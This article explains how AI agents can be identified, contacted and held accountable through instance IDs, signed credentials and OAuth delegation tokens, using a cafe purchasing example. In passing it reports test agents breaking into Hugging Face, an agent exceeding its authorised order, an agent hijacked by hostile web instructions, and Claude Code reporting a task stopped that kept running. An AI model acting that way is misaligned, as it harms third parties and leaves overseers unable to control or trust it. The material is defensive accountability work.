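# Addressability of AI systems: names, channels and credentials for reaching a particular AI and holding someone to account

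## What it takes to address an AI system

An entity is addressable if others can identify it as a particular entity, contact it and make it face consequences. People and companies are addressable: they can receive a bill or a court summons, and they face consequences for ignoring it. An AI system is addressable mostly through whoever runs it, if at all. This mattered little while AI systems only produced text for their users to read. But AI agents, which take actions in the world such as sending email, running code or paying for goods, also affect strangers, who may want to complain, refuse further dealings or sue.

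Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe addressability as having a "stable locus" or a "proper name", so that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its obligations or of how it uses its rights. The paper's wider theory is that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because doing so is useful, whether or not the holder is conscious. The definition of addressability doesn't depend on that theory, since someone who thinks no AI should ever count as a person still has to know which system sent an invoice and where to reply.

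### Identifier, channel, credential

In practice, an address has three parts. An identifier is a unique string that refers to one entity. A channel is a route by which a message, complaint, order or legal notice reaches that entity. A credential is a signed statement about an entity that others can check, for instance that an identifier belongs to the party now using it. These parts do not correspond one to one with the three abilities in the definition. Imposing a consequence usually requires all three parts, plus something that the entity or its owner stands to lose.

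In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The attack traffic carried no identifier that gave Hugging Face a standard way to work out that it should call OpenAI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to split evidence. The victim sees the actions and the network traffic. The company hosting the model holds logs that would reveal the account, but an outside complaint gives it no efficient way to find the right session among the many it runs at once. Ordinary detective work did eventually identify OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues accept that such work is enough for any single incident and that human attackers pose the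 same problem, but they worry that agents can generate incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time.

In other cases the system is easy to identify but the channel is missing. On 27 September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless Waymo taxi. They could identify the car, but there was no driver to ticket, so they had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. California has since created a formal channel. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force from 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer leaves it where the car keeps its registration papers, hands it to the company's representative at the scene or, if there was no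 traffic stop, sends it to an address the manufacturer has already listed. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous, and can lose its permit if it fails to do so.

The new law also requires a 24-hour priority telephone line and a two-way voice link from the car to a remote operator, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. An early version of the bill, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024), also required the remote operator to be able to disable the car. Piedmont Exedra noted that the bill did not attach a specific punishment to the notices. They have force because the state can withdraw the permit that the manufacturer needs.

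An agent's own credential is the part most often missing in everyday use. People who want an agent to shop or file reports for them commonly give it their own username and password. The website's records then show that the customer did whatever the agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, warns that this practice opens gaps in accountability, most seriously in finance and health care, where firms depend on non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot later deny having made a transaction. A customer who has shared a password can plausibly deny a purchase, and the shop has no evidence either way.

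Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* (2026) describes a workplace assistant with its own permissions and its own entries in the logs of the services it uses. An administrator can revoke all its permissions at once by disabling that identity, without searching through employees' accounts. All the public channels in a workspace share one identity and each private channel has its own, so an identity does not pick out a single running system. In direct messages, some tools still run as the user. A log entry therefore shows which set of permissions Claude was using, but may not by itself show which conversation led to the action.

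### How people, companies, aircraft and websites got their addresses

A person has a body, which is in one place at a time, and society adds a name and government papers. A company has no body, so the law supplies substitutes. Registration gives it a name and usually a number. Delaware, where many American companies register, also requires a new limited liability company to list a registered office and a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that many American states do not require such companies to disclose their owners. Anyone can still serve papers on the company. An entity can therefore be fully addressable while the people behind it stay hidden, which is important in later disputes over what an AI's address should reveal.

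An aircraft's tail number identifies one particular machine, such as a single Boeing 747, and lets people look up its incident and maintenance history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses tail numbers as a model for identifying AI systems, along with the serial numbers that let manufacturers recall faulty products. An entry can also cover a whole class, so that a defect in one type of engine appears in the record of every aircraft that has it.

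Websites come closest to what an AI agent would need, because everything about them happens over a network. The domain name is the identifier, and the network uses it to route messages to the right server, so the name leads straight to the channel. A certificate, a kind of credential, assures the browser that the server answering really does belong to that domain. It gives no assurance that the shop behind the domain is honest. Browsers warn users away from sites without a valid certificate, and that warning is a consequence of sorts, one that no court has to order. (Maritime law has an older arrangement again, under which a claimant can sue the ship itself.)

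Each of these identifiers keeps working because it is attached to something hard to replace, such as an airframe, a body or a domain that customers already know. Companies are the weakest case because an owner can close one that owes money and open a similar one the next week. This practice is common, and the new business is known as a phoenix company.

### What an AI system lacks

An AI system has several layers, and a name could refer to any of them. The model is the trained weights, in effect a very large file of numbers, and many running systems can share it. An instance is one running use of an AI system, with its own user and interaction history; a single chat session is roughly one instance. Chan and colleagues single out instances because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if one has been given different instructions, has malfunctioned or has been compromised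 by an attacker. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent as an interaction history, particular data, some tools and the code that connects them to a model. An agent often works through several instances.

The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for users, which may or may not be the company that trained the model. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Delegation is the grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another.

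With a human employee, most of this is tied to one body. The person who read the instructions and signed the order is also the one an employer can telephone, dismiss or take to court. An AI agent has no equivalent. One conversation with a language model can move between computing chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues observe, so the agent can't be identified with a single machine. The same model can also run in thousands of instances at once, so it doesn't have to be in one place.

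An AI can also change its identity easily. Leibo and colleagues say it lacks "identity friction". People find it hard to shed their fingerprints and acquaintances, whereas an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. They did not measure that figure, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier.

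Existing labels are not enough to address a particular AI system. A user account distinguishes one customer from another but does not distinguish between a customer's agents. An API key, the string of characters that a program sends to gain access to a service, typically identifies a user or a device, and only to that service. A program can send its name with each request, but any impostor can send the same name. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of digital identity, which for decades has assumed that only humans and legally constituted organisations take part.

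Estonia has announced a plan to issue "AI ID codes" to agents to make clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia's AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would prove effective or practical at scale.

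### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most of the proposed credentials rely on the cryptography that already protects websites, which works in a few steps.

A program generates two very large, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the private key, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the program puts the message and the private key into a formula that produces the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then use a second formula to check that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message. The check fails if even one character has changed. To make sure that the other party holds the key now and is not replaying an old signature, the checker can ask it to sign a fresh random number.

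The public key is only a number, so the checker needs to know whose it is. A third party verifies that an applicant is entitled to a certain name, then signs a certificate, a statement that links the name to the applicant's public key. X.509 is the standard format for certificates, and browsers come with a list of the third parties whose signatures they accept. A certificate has an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it sooner.

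Firms have started to sell the same thing for agents. Keyfactor gives each agent its own X.509 certificate, and Biometric Update's *Agentic AI working groups ask what happens* quotes the company's promise of an identity that "cannot be forged or accidentally shared". That promise is too strong, because a private key is data and anyone who obtains a copy can sign as the agent.

Certificates help with authentication, which establishes a party's identity. Access tokens usually handle authorization, which establishes what that party may do. Under OAuth 2.0, the common standard, the user logs in to a service directly and approves a limited permission. The service then issues the agent a token for that permission, so the agent never sees the user's password. The token is often a short piece of signed text that records who issued it, which service should accept it, what it allows and when it expires.

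Many tokens are bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever presents them. NIST says that bearer tokens and fixed API keys "do not prove identity" and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The remedy is proof of possession. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and the agent must sign with the matching private key when it presents the token, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

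Authentication and authorization can each happen without the other. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave the permission.

### A wrong order

Ordinary transactions involve all of this. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes agents that work alone or in groups to compare prices and buy with stored payment details. Srinivasan (2026), writing on liability law, says that behind such agents there is usually a main agent that splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, often from different companies.

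Suppose the owner of a café asks a purchasing assistant for twenty boxes of paper cups and rules out one supplier. The assistant starts three helpers. One compares prices, another checks delivery dates, and the last uses her stored card to order two hundred boxes from the supplier she ruled out. By the time the boxes arrive, all three helpers have stopped running. The café owner is the principal. One company is the deployer of the assistant, a second built the ordering helper, and both products run on a model from a third company.

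The supplier cannot tell which helper was at fault, because the order, card number and delivery address it has do not show that any helpers were involved. The deployer's records may not show which one was at fault either if the three shared one token. The helper that placed the order may have copied a mistake from the one that compared prices.

The supplier wants to know whether the sale is binding, but it is unclear whose authority the purchase was made on. The owner authorised twenty boxes. Her assistant passed some authority on, but perhaps without her limits, and the token may simply have allowed purchases on the card.

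The owner and the supplier can phone each other, but neither has an obvious way to reach the firm that built the ordering helper, and that firm may be the only one able to correct the fault.

Someone also has to decide what to stop. The helper is no longer running, but the assistant can start another just like it. Cancelling the card would halt the café's other purchases, and withdrawing the model would cut off many customers who have no connection to the order. The narrowest remedy is to revoke the ordering helper's own token, if it had one.

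Four views have formed about what an address should pick out in a case like this.

- Chan and colleagues would give every instance its own ID, here each of the three helpers, with links to the instance that created it, so that a complaint leads to the system that misbehaved.
- Kech (2026), writing for the foundation that oversees a worldwide scheme of company identifiers, wants the trail to end at the organisation behind the agent, much as Arbel and colleagues want a "thin identity" that links each AI action to a human principal.
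- Leibo and colleagues would make some AIs parties that the law can sanction directly, chiefly for cases where nobody can find an owner, and Arbel and colleagues would do it through a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own.
- Flanagan would have each service learn only what the transaction requires, which for the paper cups might be no more than proof of permission to buy, because an identifier that follows an agent from shop to shop can also expose the person it works for.

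## The case for giving every running instance an ID

When Chan and colleagues made their proposal in 2024, a few commercial AI systems could already search the web and send email. The researchers wanted strangers dealing with such a system to be able to look up what it was and whom to contact about it. Instances of the same model can behave very differently, so a label for the whole product would not be enough. By their definition, two instances do not affect each other unless they interact or act on something they share, such as the same user's bank account. (The researchers acknowledge that this separation can fail, for example if one chip runs two instances and an error mixes up the computations.) Someone deciding whether to deal with an instance therefore wants to know the history of that instance and of any instances it came from.

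### What an ID contains

An ID in this scheme consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier can be random or encode something useful, such as the instance's start time. The attributes are any other information that might help someone dealing with the instance, and the ID can include them or link to them. They might cover past incidents, safety certifications, the deployer's instructions to the system, or the system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities and risks. An incident history could cover one instance, all of one user's instances, or every version of GPT-4.

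For a first version, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an instance's ID link only to the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. An ancestor is an instance that created this one or whose history this one inherited, and a descendant is the reverse. They think these links would be a simple way to test whether identifying instances is useful.

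The ID accompanies whatever the instance sends out. A website would receive it inside the agent's request, and a person might see it by hovering over an icon. Recipients would sometimes have to pass it on. For example, a bank that makes a payment for an AI system should give the ID to the other party. Deployers could hide some of the ID's attributes from some recipients, since the instructions given to a system may contain private details.

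None of the existing labels reliably identifies a single running instance. User accounts and API keys are too coarse. Watermarks can show that an AI produced a text or image, but not which system. A system card describes all instances of a system. ORCID numbers look closer to what is needed because each is meant to identify one researcher, but anyone can claim another researcher's ORCID, and there is no reliable way to check the claim.

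### Which systems get a new ID

Chan and colleagues suggest the format `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first half, and the second half is unique to each instance. A system here means a model together with the software that runs it, so ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 have different system identifiers.

- A user who starts a new chat creates a new instance, which gets a new ID.
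- A user who reopens a saved chat gets the old ID back, because earlier events in the chat still shape how the system behaves. A new ID with a link to the old one would also work.
- A user who asks for an answer to be generated again creates a second branch of the conversation. The two branches can continue separately, so each gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.
- A composite, which combines several instances, gets a new ID with links to its parts, since the parts can go on running without it.
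- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, can change how a system behaves. The result gets a new first half, linked to that of the original system.

In the café example, suppose the price and delivery helpers run on the assistant's own software, while the ordering helper is another firm's product. The IDs might look like this, with invented names.

| Running system | ID | Ancestor | Descendants |
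|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant | `cafebuyer-3:a41` | none | `cafebuyer-3:a42`, `cafebuyer-3:a43`, `orderbot-7:k09` |
| Price helper | `cafebuyer-3:a42` | `cafebuyer-3:a41` | none |
| Delivery helper | `cafebuyer-3:a43` | `cafebuyer-3:a41` | none |
| Ordering helper | `orderbot-7:k09` | `cafebuyer-3:a41` | none |

The supplier receives `orderbot-7:k09` with the order for two hundred boxes. The first half of the ID identifies the firm behind the ordering helper, and the second half lets that firm find the right session in its records, even though the helper has stopped running. The ancestor link identifies the assistant, and the assistant's list of descendants includes the price helper, where the mistake may have started. The supplier still does not know whether the sale is binding, because the IDs don't show how many boxes the owner authorised.

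The links only exist if a deployer notices that a new instance has appeared. That is easy when the user presses a "new chat" button, but much harder when a user joins two of the deployer's instances with software on a home computer. A user can also copy an old conversation into a new chat by hand, which breaks the link to the ancestor. Deployers could look for this by comparing inputs across a user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider that invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

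### When to trust an ID

A supplier that receives an ID can rely on it only if four conditions hold:

1. The ID is the same as the one its author created.
2. The claimed author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that the supplier is dealing with.
4. The supplier trusts the author, who would usually be the deployer.

Each of the first three conditions has a matching attack. In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to someone else, such as a respected deployer. In instance spoofing, the attacker uses a genuine ID for a different system. For example, a fraudster's bot might order cups as `orderbot-7:k09`.

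Chan and colleagues suggest existing technologies for protecting IDs. The encrypted connections that websites already use would prevent tampering, and digital signatures would expose an invented ID. They suggest countering instance spoofing with C2PA, a standard for attaching signed claims to content, which could tie an ID to particular outputs of an instance. They offer these as illustrations and did not test them.

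They set aside the fourth condition and the question of whether the attributes are accurate. A trusted deployer can sign an ID that links to an out-of-date document. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID linking to that card would have given users of the newer versions a description of the older one.

### Two scenarios, and what existing tools could do

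In one scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, a user leaves an agent running to collect recommendations from search engines, shops and discussion forums. The agent malfunctions, perhaps because a web page contained hostile instructions, and begins to spam the forums and overload other services. Each service has received the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and report it to the deployer. After several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates, and can shut down the instance and tell the user.

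A service can already cancel the agent's token and block its internet address, but this protects only that service, and the agent can carry on elsewhere. The services could also alert the user, who could switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues therefore describe IDs as a backup for when users are careless or have many agents running in the background. They add that it is unclear how much damage such an agent would do, and that deployers might ignore reports they receive.

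The other scenario involves a deliberate crime. A user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its call records. After victims complain, the police take the IDs from those records, obtain the deployers' logs (with a warrant if necessary) and follow the ancestor links back to the original agent and its user.

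The authors concede that IDs might only save time here, since the police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses if the telephone company had recorded them. They also concede that the scammer could choose deployers that do not issue IDs, or run the agents without a deployer, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without IDs. The malfunctioning agent is the stronger case because its user has nothing to hide and would probably leave the ID switched on.

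Chocron and colleagues have since developed a way to trace an agent that shows no ID. An authority plants something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a message. It then asks the company hosting the model to search its logs from around that time, which reveals the session and the account. When operators did not try to hide, a plain text search recovered every code planted in a conversation. But some agents summarise web pages before the model reads them, and the summary can omit the code. The researchers therefore also planted combinations of broader features, such as tone and topic, and recovered 96 to 97 per cent of marked sessions. The same search wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked conversations and 10.6 per cent of unmarked web pages. A large company runs many sessions at once, so even the lower rate could produce a long list of innocent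 accounts to check.

This method spares ordinary users from routinely registering their agents or disclosing an identity. It does not cover models that people run on their own machines, which are also a problem for IDs. In the café case, the supplier's order number might serve as the distinctive text if the ordering helper had read it and the model company still had the logs. That could identify the firm that built the helper. Finding the price helper would take more work, whereas ancestor and descendant links would already record the connection.

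### Limits, and a recommendation of small trials

Systems that users run themselves are the largest gap in the 2024 proposal, since they have no deployer to issue the ID. If services started to require IDs, these users would be locked out unless they could get them easily. Chan and colleagues mention one possible model, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated the issuing of website certificates, but leave the details to later work.

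People could also lend their IDs. The risk to their own reputations might deter some lenders, but someone with a good ID could still buy goods for someone else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. If IDs became common but remained easy to fake, an innocent user could be blamed for a stranger's spam and lack the expertise to show what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues say investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Recipients may also ignore IDs or misread their attributes, and companies could use them to track users across services.

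Another worry is that if IDs work well, AI systems that have them might come to deal mainly with each other. People who would rather do without an ID might then have little choice but to accept one.

Given these doubts, the authors recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. A service could limit how many requests it accepts from an instance without an ID, but should still let that instance in. It could also let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Governments could require certain services, such as banks handling large transactions, to ask for IDs.

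### What changed in 2025

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as one of several shared systems that agents will need. It defines an instance as including its tools, memory and interaction history, and compares it to a process in an operating system, which is one running copy of a program with its own number. An operating system can use that number to monitor or restrict one process, and an agent ID could similarly allow action against the one agent causing harm.

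The 2025 paper also separates three things that the earlier ID combined. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, certification provides checked claims about the agent, and the ID identifies the instance and can be used to present the other two. An agent could therefore have an ID without publicly revealing who is behind it.

Chan and colleagues warn that IDs also create new dangers. An attacker who obtained the activity log for an ID could work out which agents were worth attacking and which websites they often visited, then plant hostile instructions on those sites. Attackers could also steal IDs. Another problem is that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even if few others adopt it. Many services also deal with ordinary programs that have no IDs, so they cannot easily turn away every visitor without one.

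### What developers have built and tested since

The full design does not seem to have had a field trial, and most agents on the market fall far short of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifying strings and internet address ranges that a website could check, and six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. This is roughly the first half of the ID that Chan and colleagues proposed.

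Some products already use ancestor links internally. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, runs each sub-agent as a separate session that stores its parent's ID. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps these links even while a session is inactive and lets an agent message its parent, children and siblings. The café's supplier would need the same links to work between companies.

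An ID also has to refer to what is actually running. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested this by using task IDs to stop tasks in coding agents. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the program kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right task. In the malfunctioning-agent scenario, a deployer with the correct ID could therefore order a shutdown and wrongly believe that it had worked. In the same tests, sub-agents inherited their parents' permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write files outside its assigned workspace if and only if its parent could.

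*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) is the published design closest to the original proposal. A company running thousands of agents usually has a single OAuth identity, so a service cannot distinguish one agent from another. Under the draft, the company's control software gives each agent session an ID and signs a short-lived statement containing it. The server that issues access tokens checks the statement and writes the ID into the token. In McGuinness's example, a project-tracking service can then trace a change to Alice and the particular agent session she acted through.

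If that session starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own ID and exchanges its parent's token for a new one, which lists the sub-agent, the parent and Alice. The new token can also grant fewer permissions. In the example, the parent can read projects and edit issues, while the sub-agent can only read. A compromised agent can still be traced when it acts through sub-agents, because its ID stays in their tokens. The service can slow down or report one session, and the token server can revoke that session's access without affecting the company's other agents.

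This would suit the café well if one company had built everything, but the café's chain crosses from one company's platform to another's. The draft has no rules of its own for such chains and leaves them to whatever arrangements the companies have made. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard that covers delegation from beginning to end.

McGuinness also admits that the token server cannot detect when a company gives the same ID to a whole pool of agents. An ID also does not stop a hijacked agent from doing anything its permissions allow. The draft is one person's proposal and expires in January 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not endorsed it.

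WorkOS already uses a similar two-part scheme in a commercial product. In its *AgentInstance* documentation, each record contains one ID for an agent's blueprint and another for the instance. Deleting an instance also deletes its sessions and cancels the tokens that renew their access. An instance can have several sessions, so it is a broader unit than the single chat that Chan and colleagues started from.

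*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving every agent an identity distinct from those of its user, its model and the agent that started it, including agents created during a task. On 16 June 2026, Estonia's prime minister approved a plan to issue ID codes to AI agents. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), the plan is concerned with what an agent may do, for instance whether it may only view data or may also draw up a payment.

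Some uses need a name that lasts much longer than a session. *AICID* (2026) describes an early registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent identifier and a public profile that lists its base model, its human operator and its published work. A journal checking a contributor's record would learn little from the ID of a single chat, since the contributor may have worked across hundreds of chats.

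## The case for tracing each action to a person or company

An instance ID could show the supplier that `orderbot-7:k09` ordered the two hundred boxes of cups, but the supplier could not collect money from that ordering helper, because it owns nothing and no court would hear a claim against it. The café owner has a bank account, and the firms that built the assistant and the helper have assets and customers to lose. People who want to trace actions to a person or company therefore think the most useful thing to know about an agent's action is who authorised it.

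The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by identity specialists at an international standards body, argues that for liability purposes an agent's identity must lead to a human or a corporation. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software vendor WSO2, proposes that an organisation name a liable person or team when it registers an agent and keep checking that the agent still has an owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use the term "thin identity" for the same link from action to human.

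Copying an agent causes much less trouble when its actions are traced to a person or company. A principal with ten thousand agents is still one debtor, and deleting the agents doesn't cancel the debt. A principal who expects to pay for mistakes also has a reason to choose a careful agent and set tight limits. Much of the law is already in place. The OpenID Foundation group points out that an agent carrying out transactions for a partner in a private equity firm is subject to the same rules as the partner. However, the approach inherits the weaknesses of company law, so an owner can still run an agent through a company with no assets.

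### Why a borrowed login breaks the trail

After a customer logs in, a website usually gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so the website can tell which account the request belongs to. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, or takes over a browser that is already logged in, its requests carry the same kind of cookie as the customer's own clicks, and the website logs both under the same account name.

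Members of the OpenID group say they have seen AI agents use people's logins in businesses where mistakes are expensive. Private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' logins to read email and documents about possible acquisitions. Insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a claim is wrongly rejected, the insurer can't tell from the log whether the adjuster or the agent rejected it. Borrowed logins also interfere with tools that detect stolen accounts by looking for changes in a person's usual behaviour.

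Shared API keys leave even less evidence. When several agents use one key, a service's log may not show which person or agent made a request. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, Gravitee surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders and found that 46 per cent still authenticated agents with shared API keys. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but a practice this common is hard to blame on a few careless firms. In the same survey, 88 per cent reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an agent in the past year, though this does not show that shared keys caused any of the incidents. The OpenID group says that in March 2026 most direct access to language models, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key.

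Giving the agent its own account would show investigators which account acted, but not who was responsible for it. Companies have long used service accounts for programs, but Kalyanasundaram notes that these accounts have no designated owner and no expiry date.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, should run under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity as well. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

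### Putting both names in a token

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say that before a service deals with a visitor, it should be able to check whether the visitor is an AI agent, which human it is acting for, and whether that human has permitted this particular action. They call this authenticated delegation.

The design uses three signed tokens. The user's ID token is the one people already get when they log in to one website through another, such as Google. An agent-ID token describes the agent. The new part is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two tokens, limits what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or a place to check for revocation. The signature is good evidence against a user who later denies having authorised the agent, but it requires ordinary users to have signing keys, or software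 that manages keys for them.

Existing OAuth standards can do something similar with a signature from the service instead of the user. Suppose the café owner buys supplies through an online marketplace, which stores her card and lists several suppliers.

1. She logs in to the marketplace and approves the purchasing assistant's request to read prices and place orders.
2. The marketplace's token server gives the assistant a one-time code, which the assistant trades for an access token. The assistant must also prove that it is the program that made the original request, so a thief can't use a stolen code.
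3. The assistant sends this token back to the server together with a credential of its own, and asks for a token that identifies them both.

The last step is called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised it in 2020 as RFC 8693. The new token might contain the following, with invented names:

```json
{
  "iss": "marketplace-login",
  "aud": "marketplace-orders",
  "sub": "cafe-owner-5521",
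  "act": { "sub": "cafebuyer-3:a41" },
  "scope": "prices:read orders:create",
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796638200
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` field identifies the actor, here the purchasing assistant. The issuer is in `iss`, the intended service in `aud` and the permissions in `scope`. The two long numbers are the token's issue and expiry times in seconds, which are ten minutes apart. The server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't change any of this.

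RFC 8693 also allows a token with a subject and no actor. The agent would then impersonate the café owner, and the log would be no better than with a shared password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with tokens that identify both parties.

The subject doesn't have to be a legal name. Here it is an account number that only the marketplace can connect to the café owner, and some designs would identify the person only by a pseudonym everywhere else. Engineers disagree about whether the actor should be a piece of software or one running instance of it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extra fields for the agent's type, model, provider and instance ID. The supplier could use the provider field to identify the organisation responsible for the agent, which could help if the café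 owner was not at fault.

This token would not have prevented the wrong order, because its `orders:create` permission covers two hundred boxes as well as twenty, and also covers the supplier the owner had ruled out. NIST's August 2026 post points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions. With it, the token could include a maximum of twenty boxes and a list of permitted suppliers, and the marketplace could reject any order outside those limits.

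To set those limits, South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft formal rules from the owner's plain-language instructions and that she check the rules before they take effect. The rules would mainly restrict which resources an agent can use, such as folders, databases and websites, because ordinary software can enforce such restrictions. A task like "draft a financial report" is much harder to define. The restrictions would still apply if someone tricked the agent. But the researchers did not test how reliably a model writes the rules, and they acknowledge that a user might miss a mistake in them.

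### What happens when a helper joins the chain

The assistant now starts the ordering helper, which needs a token of its own. In another exchange, the server can remove the permission to read prices and add the helper as the new actor:

```json
{
  "iss": "marketplace-login",
  "aud": "marketplace-orders",
  "sub": "cafe-owner-5521",
  "act": {
    "sub": "orderbot-7:k09",
    "act": { "sub": "cafebuyer-3:a41" }
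  },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "iat": 1796637660,
  "exp": 1796637960
}
```

The café owner is still the subject. The outer `act` field identifies the helper, which is acting now, and the inner one identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers.

RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors as background information. A service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the subject and scope. Suppose the marketplace had blocked `cafebuyer-3:a41` after complaints. Under the standard, the marketplace's order system should not refuse the helper's order merely because the blocked assistant appears in the inner field. The token server could have refused the exchange, but only if it had a record of the block. The inner names are therefore more useful for investigating harm afterwards than for preventing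 it.

They are also only as reliable as the server that wrote them. The helper's token carries only the token server's signature, not the assistant's. South's white paper says the last service in a chain should be able to verify every step back to the user, but with nested `act` fields it has to trust the token server about the earlier steps. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to list earlier actors at all, or to give each new agent fewer permissions than the last.

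A company can manage both problems internally by configuring its own server. But the ordering helper comes from another firm, so the marketplace's server needs a way to recognise that firm's credentials. The OpenID group describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and then to a service agent. The service at the end may receive only the last agent's identity, not that of the person who made the request. Engineers are developing transaction tokens to carry this information across several steps, but few companies use them yet.

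Even a complete chain would omit the price helper, because the ordering helper got no authority from it. The token shows how permission reached the ordering helper, but not where the helper got its information. To trace that information, an investigator would need the deployer's logs or an instance ID's list of descendants.

Sometimes an action can't be traced to anyone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has let programs register with a service automatically. South warns that this can create large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. Such a client has an identifier and can get credentials, but there is no one to contact when it misbehaves.

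Other agents have too many principals. The OpenID group gives the example of an assistant in a workplace chat channel with twelve members, each with different permissions. OAuth is designed for one person granting access, so it has no rule for whose permissions the assistant should use. The assistant could have only the permissions that all twelve members share, or every permission that any of them has. A log entry that identifies only the channel would not show who requested the action.

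### Cancelling permission

If the café owner notices the wrong order, she will want to stop the assistant and everything it started. The token server can immediately refuse further exchanges, but a token it has already issued may keep working until it expires, because many services check only the signature and the expiry date. The tokens in the example above last a few minutes, but members of the OpenID group have found companies using tokens that last four months.

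Some newer kinds of token, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to its token and pass the restricted version to a helper without contacting the issuer. This is faster than token exchange and works offline. But the issuer may have no record of the helper's token, so cancelling the agent's access doesn't reliably stop the helper.

One remedy is for services to alert each other when someone withdraws permission, and the OpenID Foundation has a standard for this. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. A single-order token would have prevented the helper from ordering again, although that one order could still have been for two hundred boxes.

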